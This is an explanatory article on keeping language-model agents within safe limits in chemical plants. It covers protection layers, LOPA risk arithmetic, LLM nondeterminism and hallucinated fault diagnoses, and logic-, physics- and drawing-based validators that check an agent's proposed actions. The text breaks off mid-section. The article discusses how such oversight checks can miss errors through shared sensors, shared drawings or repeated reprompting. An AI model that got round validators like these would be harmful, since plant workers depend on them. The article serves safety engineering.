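# Keeping generative AI agents within safe process limits in chemical plants

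## How chemical plants are kept safe and why generative models fit poorly

A chemical plant makes its products by keeping temperatures, pressures, flows and levels within limits, and nearly all of this control is automated. Instruments measure the process, and controllers compare the measurements with target values, called setpoints, and adjust valves and pumps accordingly. Operators in a control room monitor the automation and step in when something goes wrong. Separate safety equipment stops the process if it strays too far.

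Engineers are now trying to give some of the operators' work to generative models, which produce output by sampling from a learned probability distribution. Most of these attempts use an agent, which is software in which a language model (a generative model of text) observes the plant, chooses actions and can send requests to other systems.

Fault handling shows why generative models are attractive. Gill, Vyas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants*, explain that when an alarm sounds, the symptom may have several causes that each need a different response, and the operator has little time to choose. Experienced operators are also getting scarce. Conventional automation helps little because it follows prewritten rules and cannot adapt to conditions its designers did not foresee, as Xia (2026) points out in *Integrating Large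 Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*. A language model can take in the alarm log, drawings and operating procedure and propose a response. Xia still finds that people have to intervene when conditions are critical to safety.

### The layers around one reactor

A stirred reactor, for example, might run at 150 °C, with a jacket that carries steam to heat the mixture and cooling water to remove heat once the reaction is under way. (All figures for this reactor are assumed.) The reaction gives off heat at a rate that rises roughly exponentially with temperature, but the cooling removes heat only in proportion to the temperature difference between the mixture and the jacket. Above some temperature, the cooling can't keep up and the reaction runs away.

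The basic control system, the plant's ordinary automation, keeps the reactor well below that point. When a thermometer reads 152 °C, the controller subtracts the setpoint, closes the steam valve a little, and repeats the process a second later. It may move its valves to any position at any time.

If the temperature still reaches 160 °C, an alarm sounds and the operator takes over. The operator may lower the setpoint, start the spare cooling pump, cut the feed or abandon the batch. This layer has the most freedom, and it is the only one that can deal with a situation nobody described in advance. An agent that requests changes like these is taking what engineers call supervisory actions.

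At 170 °C, the safety instrumented system shuts off the steam and opens an emergency cooling line. This fixed rule is called an interlock, and the shutdown it forces is called a trip. The system has no other function and uses its own thermometer, logic and valves. The basic control system cannot override it. The only protection beyond the trip is a relief valve on top of the vessel, which has no electronics. A spring holds the valve shut until the pressure inside the vessel forces it open.

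Engineers estimate what such layers are worth with layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. They start from the frequency of some initiating event and multiply it by each layer's probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the layer does not work when the process needs it:

accidents per year = initiating events per year × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

Suppose the cooling water fails once in ten years, the operator misses or mishandles the alarm one time in ten, the trip fails one time in 20, and the relief valve fails one time in ten. The reactor would then burst 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00005 times a year, or once in 20,000 years. That would meet a company target of at most one burst in 10,000 years. The calculation leaves out the control loop because the loop works by adjusting the cooling water, so it can't help once the water fails. Safety standards also limit how much risk reduction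 a company may claim for some layers, even if its own calculations show more.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the controller, the alarm and the trip all rely on one thermometer. If it drifts until it reads 20 degrees low, the controller heats the reactor to a true 170 °C while the screen shows 150, no alarm sounds, and the trip does not activate. That single fault disables three layers and leaves only the relief valve. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, call independence the method's most important rule, and Bridges and Dowell helped invent the method. Two loops in the basic control system count as two layers only if they have separate sensors, input cards, processors, output cards and valves. The rule also covers people, so one shift crew may appear only once in a scenario.

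A screening table from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) gives the basic control system a failure probability of 0.1, provided that the system played no part in starting the problem. If an agent sends a harmful setpoint, the basic control system carries it out, so the plant can hardly count that system as a defence.

The same table gives a relief valve a failure probability of 0.01. In company studies reported by Bridges and colleagues, the valve itself failed with a probability of 0.001 to 0.02. The manual block valves next to it, which maintenance crews close to take the relief valve out, were found shut with a probability of about 0.01 to 0.04, even though they were tagged as sealed open. The committee that wrote the industry's guidebook therefore settled on 0.1 for a relief valve with ordinary block valves, until a site proves by independent audit that its error rate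 is below 0.005 or fits something more reliable. This is why the reactor example above uses 0.1 for its relief valve. Bridges and colleagues also find that most companies have no programme for testing how operators respond to critical alarms.

A layer also protects only against the hazards it was designed for. In December 2007 a reactor exploded at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, after a runaway reaction that the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) in 2009 traced to an inadequate cooling system. The relief valve was not sized for a runaway reaction, and the cooling had no backup, according to H2Tools, a hydrogen-safety resource. In November 2024 the pressure from another runaway reaction exceeded the relief system's capacity at a food-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky. The vessel ruptured and two workers died, according to Processing Magazine's *Chemical Safety Board finds runaway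 reaction caused Louisville reactor explosion*. When a relief valve is not sized for a hazard, its probability of failing to protect against that hazard is close to 1.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one, about 3.5 English characters on average for the Claude models, going by Anthropic's *Glossary*. For every token i in its vocabulary the model computes a score z, and the software around it turns the scores into probabilities:

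pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. T is the sampling temperature, which is unrelated to the reactor temperature.

Say the reactor is running hot, the text so far ends with "the most likely cause is a", and only three continuations matter, each treated as one token. A fouled jacket has a score of 2, a stuck valve 1 and a failed pump 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5 they are 87%, 12% and just under 2%. As T approaches zero, the probability of the fouled jacket approaches 100%. The rest of the answer builds on whichever cause is drawn, so one early draw can determine the whole plan.

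The scores come from patterns in the training text and from the prompt, and nothing in this procedure checks the answer against the reactor itself. A fluent answer that conflicts with the facts, the measurements or the physics of the plant is called a hallucination. Gill and his co-authors link hallucinations in this setting to the model's lack of knowledge about the particular plant, and warn that these errors can lead to unsafe plant states.

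A hallucination might be a request to close valve XV-2041 when no such valve appears on the piping and instrumentation diagram (P&ID), the drawing that shows the equipment and how it connects. This is probably the least harmful kind, since the control system has nothing to move and the plant loses only time. A request that uses a real tag from the neighbouring vessel is worse. The model may also misdiagnose a fault, such as by reporting a fouled jacket when the thermometer has drifted, and everything it then recommends will be reasonable for the wrong fault. It may also get the direction wrong and raise the jacket setpoint on a reactor that is already too hot. That request names a real tag, has the right format and may well lie inside the permitted range.

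*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in control systems, distinguishes timeouts from hallucinations. If a call to the model times out, the control system keeps the last setpoint, much as it would after losing a network packet. But a hallucination gives the plant a new command, and nothing in the command shows that it is wrong.

### What "deterministic" has to mean

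People who object to language models in process control tend to say that control must be deterministic. The word combines three demands: the same input should give the same output, the output should arrive in time, and engineers should be able to show the worst case in advance.

The reactor's temperature controller meets all of them. It applies a fixed formula on a fixed cycle, its valve cannot travel beyond fully open, and an engineer can work out before start-up how the loop will respond to a disturbance. The relief valve's opening pressure varies by a few per cent from one test to the next, so it is not strictly repeatable, but this is acceptable because the designer knows the range and allows for it. Safety depends mainly on a known worst case and a timely response, while repeatability greatly helps engineers test a system and investigate what it did.

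The usual proposal for making a language model deterministic is to set the sampling temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token. In theory, the same prompt then always produces the same answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, tested this by sending one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model returned 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", and the texts diverged from there.

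The answers varied because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition changes the last digits of the sum. A server handles many users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition. Other users' traffic can therefore change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. After the company rewrote the relevant routines so that the order never depends on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the faster of the company's two repeatable versions took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

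So a plant that runs its own model can get repeatable outputs, provided it also keeps the hardware the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors also change the responses, especially in reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps in which a small early difference can grow. A plant that rents its model has fewer options. Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that temperature zero "never guaranteed identical outputs", and the company's main models since Claude Opus 4.7 return an error if a customer sets any sampling temperature other than the default. Its small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, can also return this error, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). The restriction is not unique to Anthropic, since *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, had to omit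 the temperature setting for several reasoning models that did not accept it.

Even perfect repeatability would be of limited help in a plant, because the same input hardly ever occurs twice. A thermometer may read 161.2 °C now and 161.3 °C a moment later. An ordinary controller would respond to that difference by moving the valve very slightly. A language model receives a different string of characters, and there is no guarantee that a small change in the string will produce only a small change in the plan. Du and Chan point out that language models lack the mathematical continuity that proofs about other learned controllers rely on.

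Adjusting the sampling temperature does not help with the second demand, an answer in time. How long a model takes depends on its size, the hardware, the network and the length of its output, and a reasoning model may write a great deal before it answers. At T2, the reactor burst about ten minutes after the first report of a cooling problem, according to EHS Today. An agent that needed a minute per proposal and had a few proposals rejected would have used up much of that time. Gill et al. require a maximum time for finding a valid action, after which a person or a predefined safety mechanism must take over. It seems right that the guarantee of a timely response should come from the time limit and the fallback.

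The worst case is harder still. Du and Chan write the model's output, say a setpoint, as θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal value and δ the error, and they assume that large errors are rare:

P(‖δ‖ > ε) ≤ β(ε)

Here β(ε) is an upper limit on the probability of an error larger than ε. If the underlying control loop can tolerate disturbances of limited size, the process then stays within a band around its target, and the band widens as the error limit grows. Du and Chan explicitly present this as a design template, not a theorem, and call the shortage of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem. The template suits a setpoint that is three degrees off much better than it suits a wrong valve, because opening a drain that should stay shut is not a small error. Using the template also requires an estimate of β, which setting the model's temperature to zero does not provide.

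Something outside the model can supply a limit. If the control system accepts setpoints only between 140 and 155 °C, and the ideal value lies in that range, then the error δ cannot exceed 15 degrees whatever the model writes. This limit does not prevent permitted actions from being dangerous in combination, but anyone can check it for the one number it covers.

A model that gives the same answer every time can still be wrong. In the example with the hot reactor, suppose the true cause is the stuck valve. With T = 1 the model gives a wrong diagnosis about three times in four, and with T = 0 it gives one every time. Worse, T = 0 removes the disagreement between repeated answers, which might have warned an operator that the case was doubtful. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for the cultural values that language models express, similarly notes that reproducible output does not guarantee that a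 test measures what it should.

### One harmful decision in 10,000

An agent that operates a reactor and makes one decision an hour makes 8,760 decisions a year. Even if only 1 in 10,000 of those decisions would drive the process to a trip limit, the agent would place an average of 0.876 demands a year on the trip and the relief valve.

These two fail together on 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5%, of demands, as before. The basic control system gets no credit, because the harmful command came through it. The operator's alarm response gets none either if the agent has taken over that role. The result is 0.876 × 0.005, or about 0.0044 accidents a year. That is one accident in roughly 230 years, about 44 times the target rate of one in 10,000 years. Before the agent was added, the cooling-water scenario gave one in 20,000 years.

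A validator, meaning a component that accepts or rejects each proposed action before anything sends it, can close the gap. If it stops a fraction s of the harmful decisions, the plant needs

0.876 × (1 − s) × 0.005 ≤ 0.0001

which gives s ≥ 0.977. The validator would have to catch about 97.7% of the harmful decisions, and catch them independently of whatever misled the agent.

The decimal is not to be taken seriously. LOPA gives an order of magnitude at best, as its originators insist, and the answer swings with the assumptions:

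| What changes | Accidents per year | Times the target | Share the validator must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the case above) | 0.0044 | 44 | 97.7% |
| An audit brings the relief valve to 0.01 | 0.00044 | 4.4 | 77% |
| The relief valve is too small for the runaway | 0.044 | 440 | 99.8% |
| The agent decides every minute | 0.26 | 2,600 | 99.96% |

The relief valve matters as much here as the model, so a plant that wants to use an agent might do well to start by checking its block valves. How often the agent makes decisions matters even more. The last row is outside the range where the method is valid, because a probability of failure on demand assumes that demands are rare, and an agent deciding every minute would produce about one demand a week.

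The assumption most likely to fail is that the validator's errors are independent of the agent's. Suppose the validator catches every harmful decision except those made when it and the agent rely on the same faulty thermometer. If those make up 5% of the harmful decisions, they all get through, and the accident rate is still twice the target. When the validator is a second language model, a shared source of error is harder to inspect, because the two models may have learned from much of the same text and may make the same wrong diagnosis.

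Only measured rates of unsafe proposals can replace the figure of 1 in 10,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher takes about 30,000 decisions in a row without a harmful one. At one decision an hour, that is almost three and a half years, and the count starts again with each new version of the model. Hosted models do not last that long. Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose identifier is dated 29 September 2025, for retirement on 30 November 2026. Running the decisions in a simulator is much faster, but it establishes only the rate in the simulator.

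### Where a constraint can act

Most of the assurance therefore has to come from constraints around the model, and engineers can intervene at several points between an alarm and a moving valve. If the model diagnoses a fouled jacket, software can test the diagnosis against a heat balance before anyone builds a plan on it. If the model proposes closing a valve, a validator can look up the valve's tag in the P&ID and check the action against written rules. A simulation can then predict the action's effect before it is carried out, which is the most likely way to catch a setpoint change in the wrong direction. Just before the valve moves, an algorithm can replace an unsafe command with the nearest one it calculates to be safe. Engineers can also build conservation of mass and energy into the model itself, which rules out some impossible answers.

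## Checking a diagnosis against the physics of the plant

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, pumped liquid into a distillation tower for about three hours while almost none flowed out. The level instrument showed the liquid slowly falling, but the 52-metre tower was filling up, and it overflowed. The relief valves discharged the liquid to a vent stack open to the air, and the vapour exploded. The blast killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007).

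Although no AI was involved, the operators had to explain a set of readings under time pressure, the kind of task that companies now want to give to language models. Their explanation was plausible, but a subtraction would have shown that it was wrong.

### The mass balance at Texas City

Matter does not disappear, so for any vessel

accumulation = inflow − outflow

At 10:10 a.m. the instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving, or about 132 and 27 cubic metres an hour. The outflow reading was false. The outlet valve was shut, and the CSB concludes that probably nothing was leaving. But even if both readings had been correct, the tower would have been gaining about 105 cubic metres an hour. The tower was 3.8 metres wide, so the level would have been rising by roughly nine metres an hour.

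The table compares the investigators' figures with two simple balances. Both assume a constant feed of 20,000 barrels a day from 9:51 a.m., when the startup resumed. The first uses only what the operators could see, including the false outflow and a false starting level of 2.7 metres. The second assumes no outflow and uses the true starting level of about 4 metres.

| Time | Level on the screen | Balance from the operators' readings | Balance with the true start and outflow | Actual level |
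|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 2.6 m | 16 m | 20 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 2.6 m | 21 m | 27 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 2.4 m | 29 m | 37 m | 43 m |

Two hours before the explosion, the operators' readings implied a level six times higher than the one on the screen. The CSB found that the control display did not give them enough information about the imbalance between the flows.

They also had an explanation for the falling level. The operator at the control board believed that the level normally dropped as the tower heated up. He had some reason to believe this, because the level had swung dramatically in 18 of the 19 startups that investigators examined, including this one. When the pressure also rose, the crew blamed overheating at the bottom of the tower, which had happened before too.

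The balance would not have shown which instrument was wrong. A feed meter reading five times too high would also have explained the contradiction, as would a large leak. The crew needed other evidence to blame the level instrument, and they had some. Operators had reported it as inaccurate before the startup, and its high-level alarm had been on since 3:09 a.m. But a second, independent alarm had failed silently, and the glass for checking the level by eye had been unreadable for years.

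The balance also would not have given the height of the liquid, because it tracks quantity and the liquid expanded as it warmed. This expansion probably explains most of the growing gap between the last two columns. By 1:04 p.m. the operator had opened the outlet, and 27,500 barrels a day were leaving while about 20,500 were entering. Based on the balance alone, the level would have seemed to be falling by four metres an hour, but it was still rising, and the tower overflowed ten minutes later. Predicting the overflow would also have required an energy balance and the liquid's density.

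### Testing an explanation with logic

Galitsky and Rybalov (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification for Preventing LLM Hallucinations in Process Control*, try to check a whole explanation, whereas a mass balance checks one quantity. They treat a hallucinated diagnosis as bad abduction. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to whatever would best explain it. For example, someone who sees a wet lawn may conclude that it rained, overlooking the possibility of a sprinkler.

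One of the faults they consider is a sticking valve. The hot reactor from earlier can show how the method would handle it, again with all figures assumed. Cooling water normally flows through the jacket at 10 kg/s, enters at 20 °C and leaves at 30 °C. Now the reactor is at 160 °C instead of 150 °C, the water flow has halved to 5 kg/s, and the water leaves at 41 °C. The controller is commanding the water valve to open almost fully. Given these readings, a language model diagnoses a fouled jacket, because deposits on the wall would keep heat in the reactor.

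Software first translates the model's text into logical statements, and a logic program then tests them. *Tackling LLM Hallucination with Abductive Reasoning* (2025), which sets out the general method with medical and everyday examples, defines such a program by three parts. P is a set of rules, such as "a fouled jacket transfers less heat" and "a reactor that loses less heat gets hotter". A is the list of causes that the program may assume. IC is a set of integrity constraints, which no explanation may break. A set of assumed causes Δ explains an observation G only if

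P ∪ Δ ⊨ G

P ∪ Δ ⊨ IC

P ∪ Δ is consistent

The symbol ⊨ means "logically implies", and ∪ combines two sets of statements. The first condition requires a mechanism, a chain of rules leading from the assumed cause to the hot reactor. The second condition can include physics, and the third excludes explanations that contradict themselves or the rules.

The fouled jacket meets the first condition, since less heat transfer does make a reactor hotter. To apply the second, engineers could write the heat balance into the constraints:

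heat removed = water flow × heat capacity × temperature rise of the water

This gives 10 × 4.2 × 10 = 420 kW normally and 5 × 4.2 × 21 = 441 kW now. Dividing each figure by the average temperature difference between the mixture and the water shows how readily the jacket transfers heat, which is 3.4 kW per degree in both cases. Fouling would lower this value, so the program rejects the diagnosis.

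An explanation can also fail because a premise is missing. If the model's output had included fouling with no reading to support it, the program would search for the smallest set of extra assumptions that completes the argument, and label them as assumptions. An operator could then see that "the jacket is fouled" was a guess and test it.

The program can return a rejected explanation to the model with the reason, so that the model can try again. This is called reprompting, and each retry gives a wrong explanation another chance to pass the check. If the check passes one wrong explanation in 20, and the model produces five independent wrong explanations in a row, the chance that at least one passes is 23%. Limiting the number of attempts therefore matters for accuracy as well as time.

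### Rival explanations

More than one cause may satisfy the constraints, so Galitsky and Rybalov have the system generate rival explanations and test whether any of them defeats the original. They call this step counter-abduction.

One possible diagnosis for the reactor is a stuck water valve. It would cause low flow, warmer water at the outlet and no response to the controller's commands, all of which match the readings. A failing pump would cause the same symptoms, but it would also lower the pressure just after the pump. If that pressure is normal, the stuck valve is the better explanation. Without a pressure gauge there, reasoning alone could not distinguish the two.

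The comparison can also use probabilities. One score in *Tackling LLM Hallucination with Abductive Reasoning* is the amount by which the evidence E raises or lowers the probability of a hypothesis H:

d(H, E) = P(H | E) − P(H)

Suppose the plant's records attribute 60% of such incidents to a fouled jacket, 30% to a stuck valve and 10% to the pump, and that the present readings would occur in 1% of fouling cases, 50% of valve cases and 2% of pump cases. Bayes' rule then gives probabilities of about 4% for fouling, 95% for the valve and 1% for the pump, so the valve replaces fouling as the most likely cause. The score is −0.56 for fouling and +0.65 for the valve.

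These inputs are hard to get. The paper notes that reliable probabilities may be unavailable, and a plant that has had two stuck valves in ten years has little data on what stuck valves usually look like. The language model's token probabilities are no substitute, since they reflect text and not the plant. *An Information-Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* (2025) proposes counting how many web pages mention a hypothesis and treating common ones as simpler. This seems like a bad idea in a plant, because it would favour the well-known faults that a language model already tends to suggest, and generating rival hypotheses is meant to correct for that tendency.

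The same paper does give a good description of the explanations a check should catch. They are too easy, meaning short, causally intuitive and wrong, even when the conclusion happens to be true. The belief that the level at Texas City was dropping because the tower was warming up fits this description.

### Weighing what operators write

The third part of the method analyses the structure of written evidence, such as shift notes and alarm logs. It splits a note into short units and classes each one as a nucleus, which carries the main point, or a satellite, which supports or qualifies it. In the note "Cooling flow low since two o'clock, although the pump sounded fine", the low flow is the nucleus and the remark about the pump is a satellite. The program turns both into logical statements, gives the nucleus more weight, and ranks the possible causes by how well they explain the weighted evidence.

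The weighting is useful when a log is long and noisy. But a detail's emphasis in a sentence can differ from its importance in the plant, and in this note the remark about the pump separates the two remaining causes. The parsing is another weakness. In *Tackling LLM Hallucination with Abductive Reasoning*, GPT-5 does the high-quality parsing, and if it misreads the text, the logic program will reason correctly from a false statement.

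Logs also leave things out. At Texas City the night shift's entry read "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." ISOM is the unit, and raff is raffinate, the liquid being fed. The day operator thought this meant that only the tower had liquid in it, but the night shift had also filled the heat exchangers and pipes. Nobody logged that the backup alarm had stayed silent, because nobody had noticed.

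### How far the evidence goes

Galitsky and Rybalov tested their method on their own set of 500 process-control scenarios, and scored a model's reasoning on its mechanism, its use of evidence and its comparison with rival explanations. They report that the method substantially reduces hallucinated explanations and makes the model's explanations more consistent with how the process physically behaves. The improvement is clearest in what they call "easy-but-wrong" cases, where an attractive explanation contradicts the plant's recorded trends.

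This result is encouraging, but it measures explanations rather than decisions. The earlier reactor calculation required a validator that stops about 97.7% of harmful decisions. A reduction in bad explanations doesn't show whether a validator meets that requirement, because some bad explanations lead to harmless actions and some good ones lead to harmful actions.

Engineers also have to write the rules, which is a modest job for a single reactor but would be a large one for a refinery with thousands of instruments, where the rules would need revising whenever the plant changed. According to *Tackling LLM Hallucination with Abductive Reasoning*, these programs can become slow in large or complex domains, and numerical limits require another kind of solver. The search becomes unmanageable if engineers allow too many possible causes, but the program rejects true explanations if the constraints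 are too strict.

### Leaving the diagnosis to another program

Another approach is to have a separate program do some or all of the diagnosis from the plant's measurements and use the language model to explain the result. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes such a system for equipment of the kind found in nuclear plants. Its diagnostic tool, PRO-AID, compares plant data with physics-based models of the components, and a language model explains the findings to the operator.

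There is good reason not to let the model look for faults alone. *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (2025) tested GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, on this task. In its best set-up, the model caught 99% of the anomalies, 73% of its alarms were correct, and its overall accuracy was also 73%. These three figures fit together only if it raised an alarm for nearly every case, normal or not. The simple rule used for comparison did the same, catching 100% of anomalies with 73% accuracy. Alarms that are nearly always on have no value in a control room, though larger and newer models may do better.

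FaultExplainer leaves the detection to statistics. Its test case is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers use as a standard test for fault diagnosis. The system applies principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns in which the measurements normally vary together. It then calculates how far the current readings lie from normal along these patterns:

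T² = Σᵢ tᵢ² / λᵢ

Here tᵢ is the current position along pattern i, and λᵢ is the usual variance along it. A large T² means something unusual is happening, and a further calculation shows which instruments contribute most to T².

The language model receives a description of the process and a list of the instruments whose readings changed most, and proposes the three most likely causes. In an example from Purdue University, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o were given the six largest changes after a sudden change in the amount of an inert component in the feed. o1 gave a more logical and quantitative account than GPT-4o, including how the control system had reacted to the fault. Both models are now old. The statistics establish that certain readings are abnormal, but the language model still supplies the explanation that connects them to a cause, and that explanation can be wrong even when all six readings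 are correct. A better model may make such errors less common but would not rule them out.

Liang and Sin (2026), in *A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes*, leave even the choice of fault to neural networks. They trained the networks on simulated runs of the Tennessee Eastman process with 52 variables and 21 types of fault. The language model receives a question from the operator, calls a network, and writes a report. If the network gives its top fault a probability of at least 0.95, the language model must report that fault. Otherwise, it must call an ensemble, a group of networks trained on different parts of the data, and report the alternatives too. On difficult faults, the ensemble was right 73.67% of the time and the single network 68.04%.

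The test used ten language models and 100 samples, half with low uncertainty and half with high. A separate language model graded the answers, giving one point if the main diagnosis was right, half a point if the true fault appeared only among the alternatives, and zero otherwise. The highest average was about 0.83, even for models that always called the correct tool. Liang and Sin conclude that the diagnostic networks limit the score, which makes sense because a model that only passes on the networks' results cannot be more accurate than the networks. Because of the half points, an average of 0.83 could mean anywhere from 66 to 83 correct main diagnoses out of 100.

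The half points don't show how useful a diagnosis is to an operator, as sample 4201 illustrates. Gemini 2.5 Flash named fault 15 as the main diagnosis with a confidence of about 30%, followed by fault 21 with 29% and fault 9 with 12%. The true fault was one of the latter two. The grader still gave the report five out of five for quality, which is defensible because the report included a plain statement that confidence was low and advice to check for symptoms of all three faults. An operator with an hour to spare would find this useful, but one with ten minutes would have three faults to investigate and no indication of which check to do first.

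The 0.95 rule depends on the network's confidence being lower when it might be wrong. If the network assigns 0.97 to the wrong fault, the ensemble never runs, and the operator gets a short, confident report. The language model has followed its instructions correctly, but it has no physical check to catch the error.

The commercial models generally followed the rule better than the open ones, but Liang and Sin note that many critical plants keep their control networks off the internet and could use only a model that runs on site. They do not present their ranking as permanent, and the models they tested have since been replaced. However, better language models would not raise the 0.83 as long as they rely on the same networks.

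### When the readings or the list of faults are wrong

All these checks start from measurements. Zong, Jia and He (2026) point out in *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference* that the inputs to an industrial prediction may be biased, delayed or stale and still look plausible. The faulty level reading at Texas City, for example, looked plausible all morning.

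Physics can expose some of these errors if the plant measures more than the minimum. Suppose the reactor's flow meter had frozen at its normal 10 kg/s when the valve stuck. The heat balance would then give 882 kW, and the jacket would seem to transfer heat twice as well as when it was new. That is implausible, so an engineer would suspect the meter.

The fault in the shared thermometer described earlier, which had drifted until it read 20 degrees low, is harder to detect. With a normal water flow, the heat balance makes the jacket appear to transfer heat about 16% better than usual, which could serve as a warning when no alarm sounds. But that figure depends entirely on the cooling water leaving 1.5 degrees warmer than normal. If the outlet thermometer reads one degree low, the 16% shrinks to 6%, and most engineers would attribute that to ordinary measurement error.

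Forcing a model's output to obey the mass balance, as some newer models do, does not remove this problem, because a calculation can conserve mass and still start from a false level.

The list of possible faults is the other weak point. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) uses a prompt for the Tennessee Eastman process that presents normal operation and five faults as a complete list and asks the model to choose one. This is reasonable in a benchmark, where the researchers know what they have simulated, but in a plant the actual fault may not be on the list. None of the six options is a faulty instrument, and the model cannot answer "none of these".

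A high probability for one cause doesn't show that the list of causes is complete. In the reactor example, the stuck valve came out at 95%. It would still come out at 95% if the readings were a hundred times less likely under all three causes, because Bayes' rule only divides the probability among the causes on the list. To detect a missing cause, the software would have to check the total probability of the readings before dividing it. A very low total suggests that the true cause, perhaps a contaminated feed that speeds up the reaction, is not on the list.

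An agent may diagnose a fault correctly and still choose an action that does harm. At 12:42 p.m. the operator at Texas City, rightly worried that no liquid was leaving the tower, began to open the outlet valve. Nobody stopped the feed, and the hot liquid leaving the tower warmed it in a heat exchanger. This quickly heated the liquid higher up in the tower, which expanded and began to boil, and the tower overflowed at 1:14 p.m.

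## Checking proposed actions against plant drawings and written rules

The P&ID of the Texas City unit would have shown the pipe from the tower's outlet to the heat exchanger that warmed its feed. Software that follows pipes on a drawing could have warned the operator that opening the outlet would affect the feed, but not that the tower would overflow half an hour later.

### An adviser without access to the valves

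Schall (2026), in *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, builds a validator on such drawings. The framework, Autonomous Action Execution, has four layers. The language model works only in the Monitor layer, which observes the plant and gives advice, and it cannot execute anything. Deterministic programs make the safety-critical decisions. A Verification agent tests each proposal, and an Execution agent handles those that pass. Schall also calls these programs agents, although they contain no language model.

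The model's advice depends on its context, a single text document. Small programs called analysers produce this document from valve and pump states, recent measurements, P&IDs and operating procedures.

Unlike a second language model, a validator made of fixed rules shares no training text with the model it checks, but both rely on the P&ID. The model reads the drawing to propose an action, and the validator checks the proposal against the same drawing. If the drawing leaves out a bypass pipe that a maintenance crew added last year, both will miss it.

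### From a drawing to a graph

Engineers draw P&IDs for people to read, but a program needs the same information as a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. Vessels, pumps, valves and instruments become nodes, and the pipes and signal lines between them become edges. Each pipe edge points in the direction of flow.

*Rule-based autocorrection of Piping and Instrumentation Diagrams (P&IDs) on graphs* (2025) describes how a program called pyDEXPI turns a drawing in DEXPI, a standard data format for P&IDs, into a graph. To limit the graph's size, the conversion keeps only tagged equipment, piping components such as valves, the actuators that move the valves, and the instruments. The paper uses the graph to find and correct design errors. Engineers write each rule as a small graph, such as a pump with no check valve after it, and the program searches the drawing for matches.

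Many plants have their drawings only on paper or as images, which are harder to digitise. Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that symbols, labels and drawing quality vary between companies and contractors. Human engineers resolve the ambiguities from context. *From text to meaning* tested a program that reads pipeline numbers on drawings from four industrial projects. It read 91.1% of them correctly, much better than standard text recognition. But if the errors are independent, the program reads all the numbers along a route of five pipes correctly only 63% of the time. Errors do the most damage where a pipe continues from one sheet to another, because the graph may then connect it to the wrong equipment.

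### One proposal, five checks

Suppose the reactor from the earlier examples is at 160 °C because its cooling-water valve has stuck. The model proposes closing feed valve FV-103, so that no fresh reactant enters. (The tags are hypothetical, and so are the details of each check below.)

Schall's validator checks whether the tag exists as a node in the graph. FV-103 does, so the proposal continues. The invented valve XV-2041 would fail this check.

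The validator also checks whether the control system can actuate the item. FV-103 passes this check because it has an actuator. The validator would reject a request to set a hand-operated valve or a thermometer, because the control system can't actuate either.

The validator next checks the action against the valve's fail state, the position a spring moves it to when it loses air or power. Engineers choose this position for safety, so a feed valve normally fails closed and a cooling-water valve normally fails open. Closing the feed valve FV-103 moves it towards its fail state, which fits the aim of making the reactor safer. Closing the cooling-water valve on a hot reactor would move it away from its fail state. The rule also has to consider the action's purpose, because a validator that rejected every move away from a fail state would never let anyone open the feed valve to start the plant.

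For the downstream check, the program computes everything that material from the valve can reach:

D(v) = { w : the graph contains a directed path from v to w }

The search starts at FV-103, follows every outgoing pipe, and continues from each new node until it finds nothing more. It might find the reactor, a product pump and a separator. If the product pump were running, it could eventually run dry, and the validator could flag that, but in this case the pump is off. A search that runs only downstream misses the feed pump, which is upstream of FV-103 and could overheat because it would now be pushing against a closed valve. An engineer would want the search to run in both directions.

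The last check compares the proposal with a list of forbidden actions written for the scenario. One entry might prohibit shutting off the cooling water while the reactor is above 100 °C. Shutting off the feed is not on the list, so the proposal passes.

### The tests on a simulated plant

Three of Schall's five scenarios come from the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated plant also used in the fault-diagnosis tests described earlier. Downs and Vogel published it in 1993 and based it on a real industrial process. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) describes a revised version. Gases react in a reactor, a condenser cools what comes out, and a separator splits the liquid from the gas. A compressor returns most of the gas to the reactor, a purge removes the rest, and a stripper cleans the liquid product.

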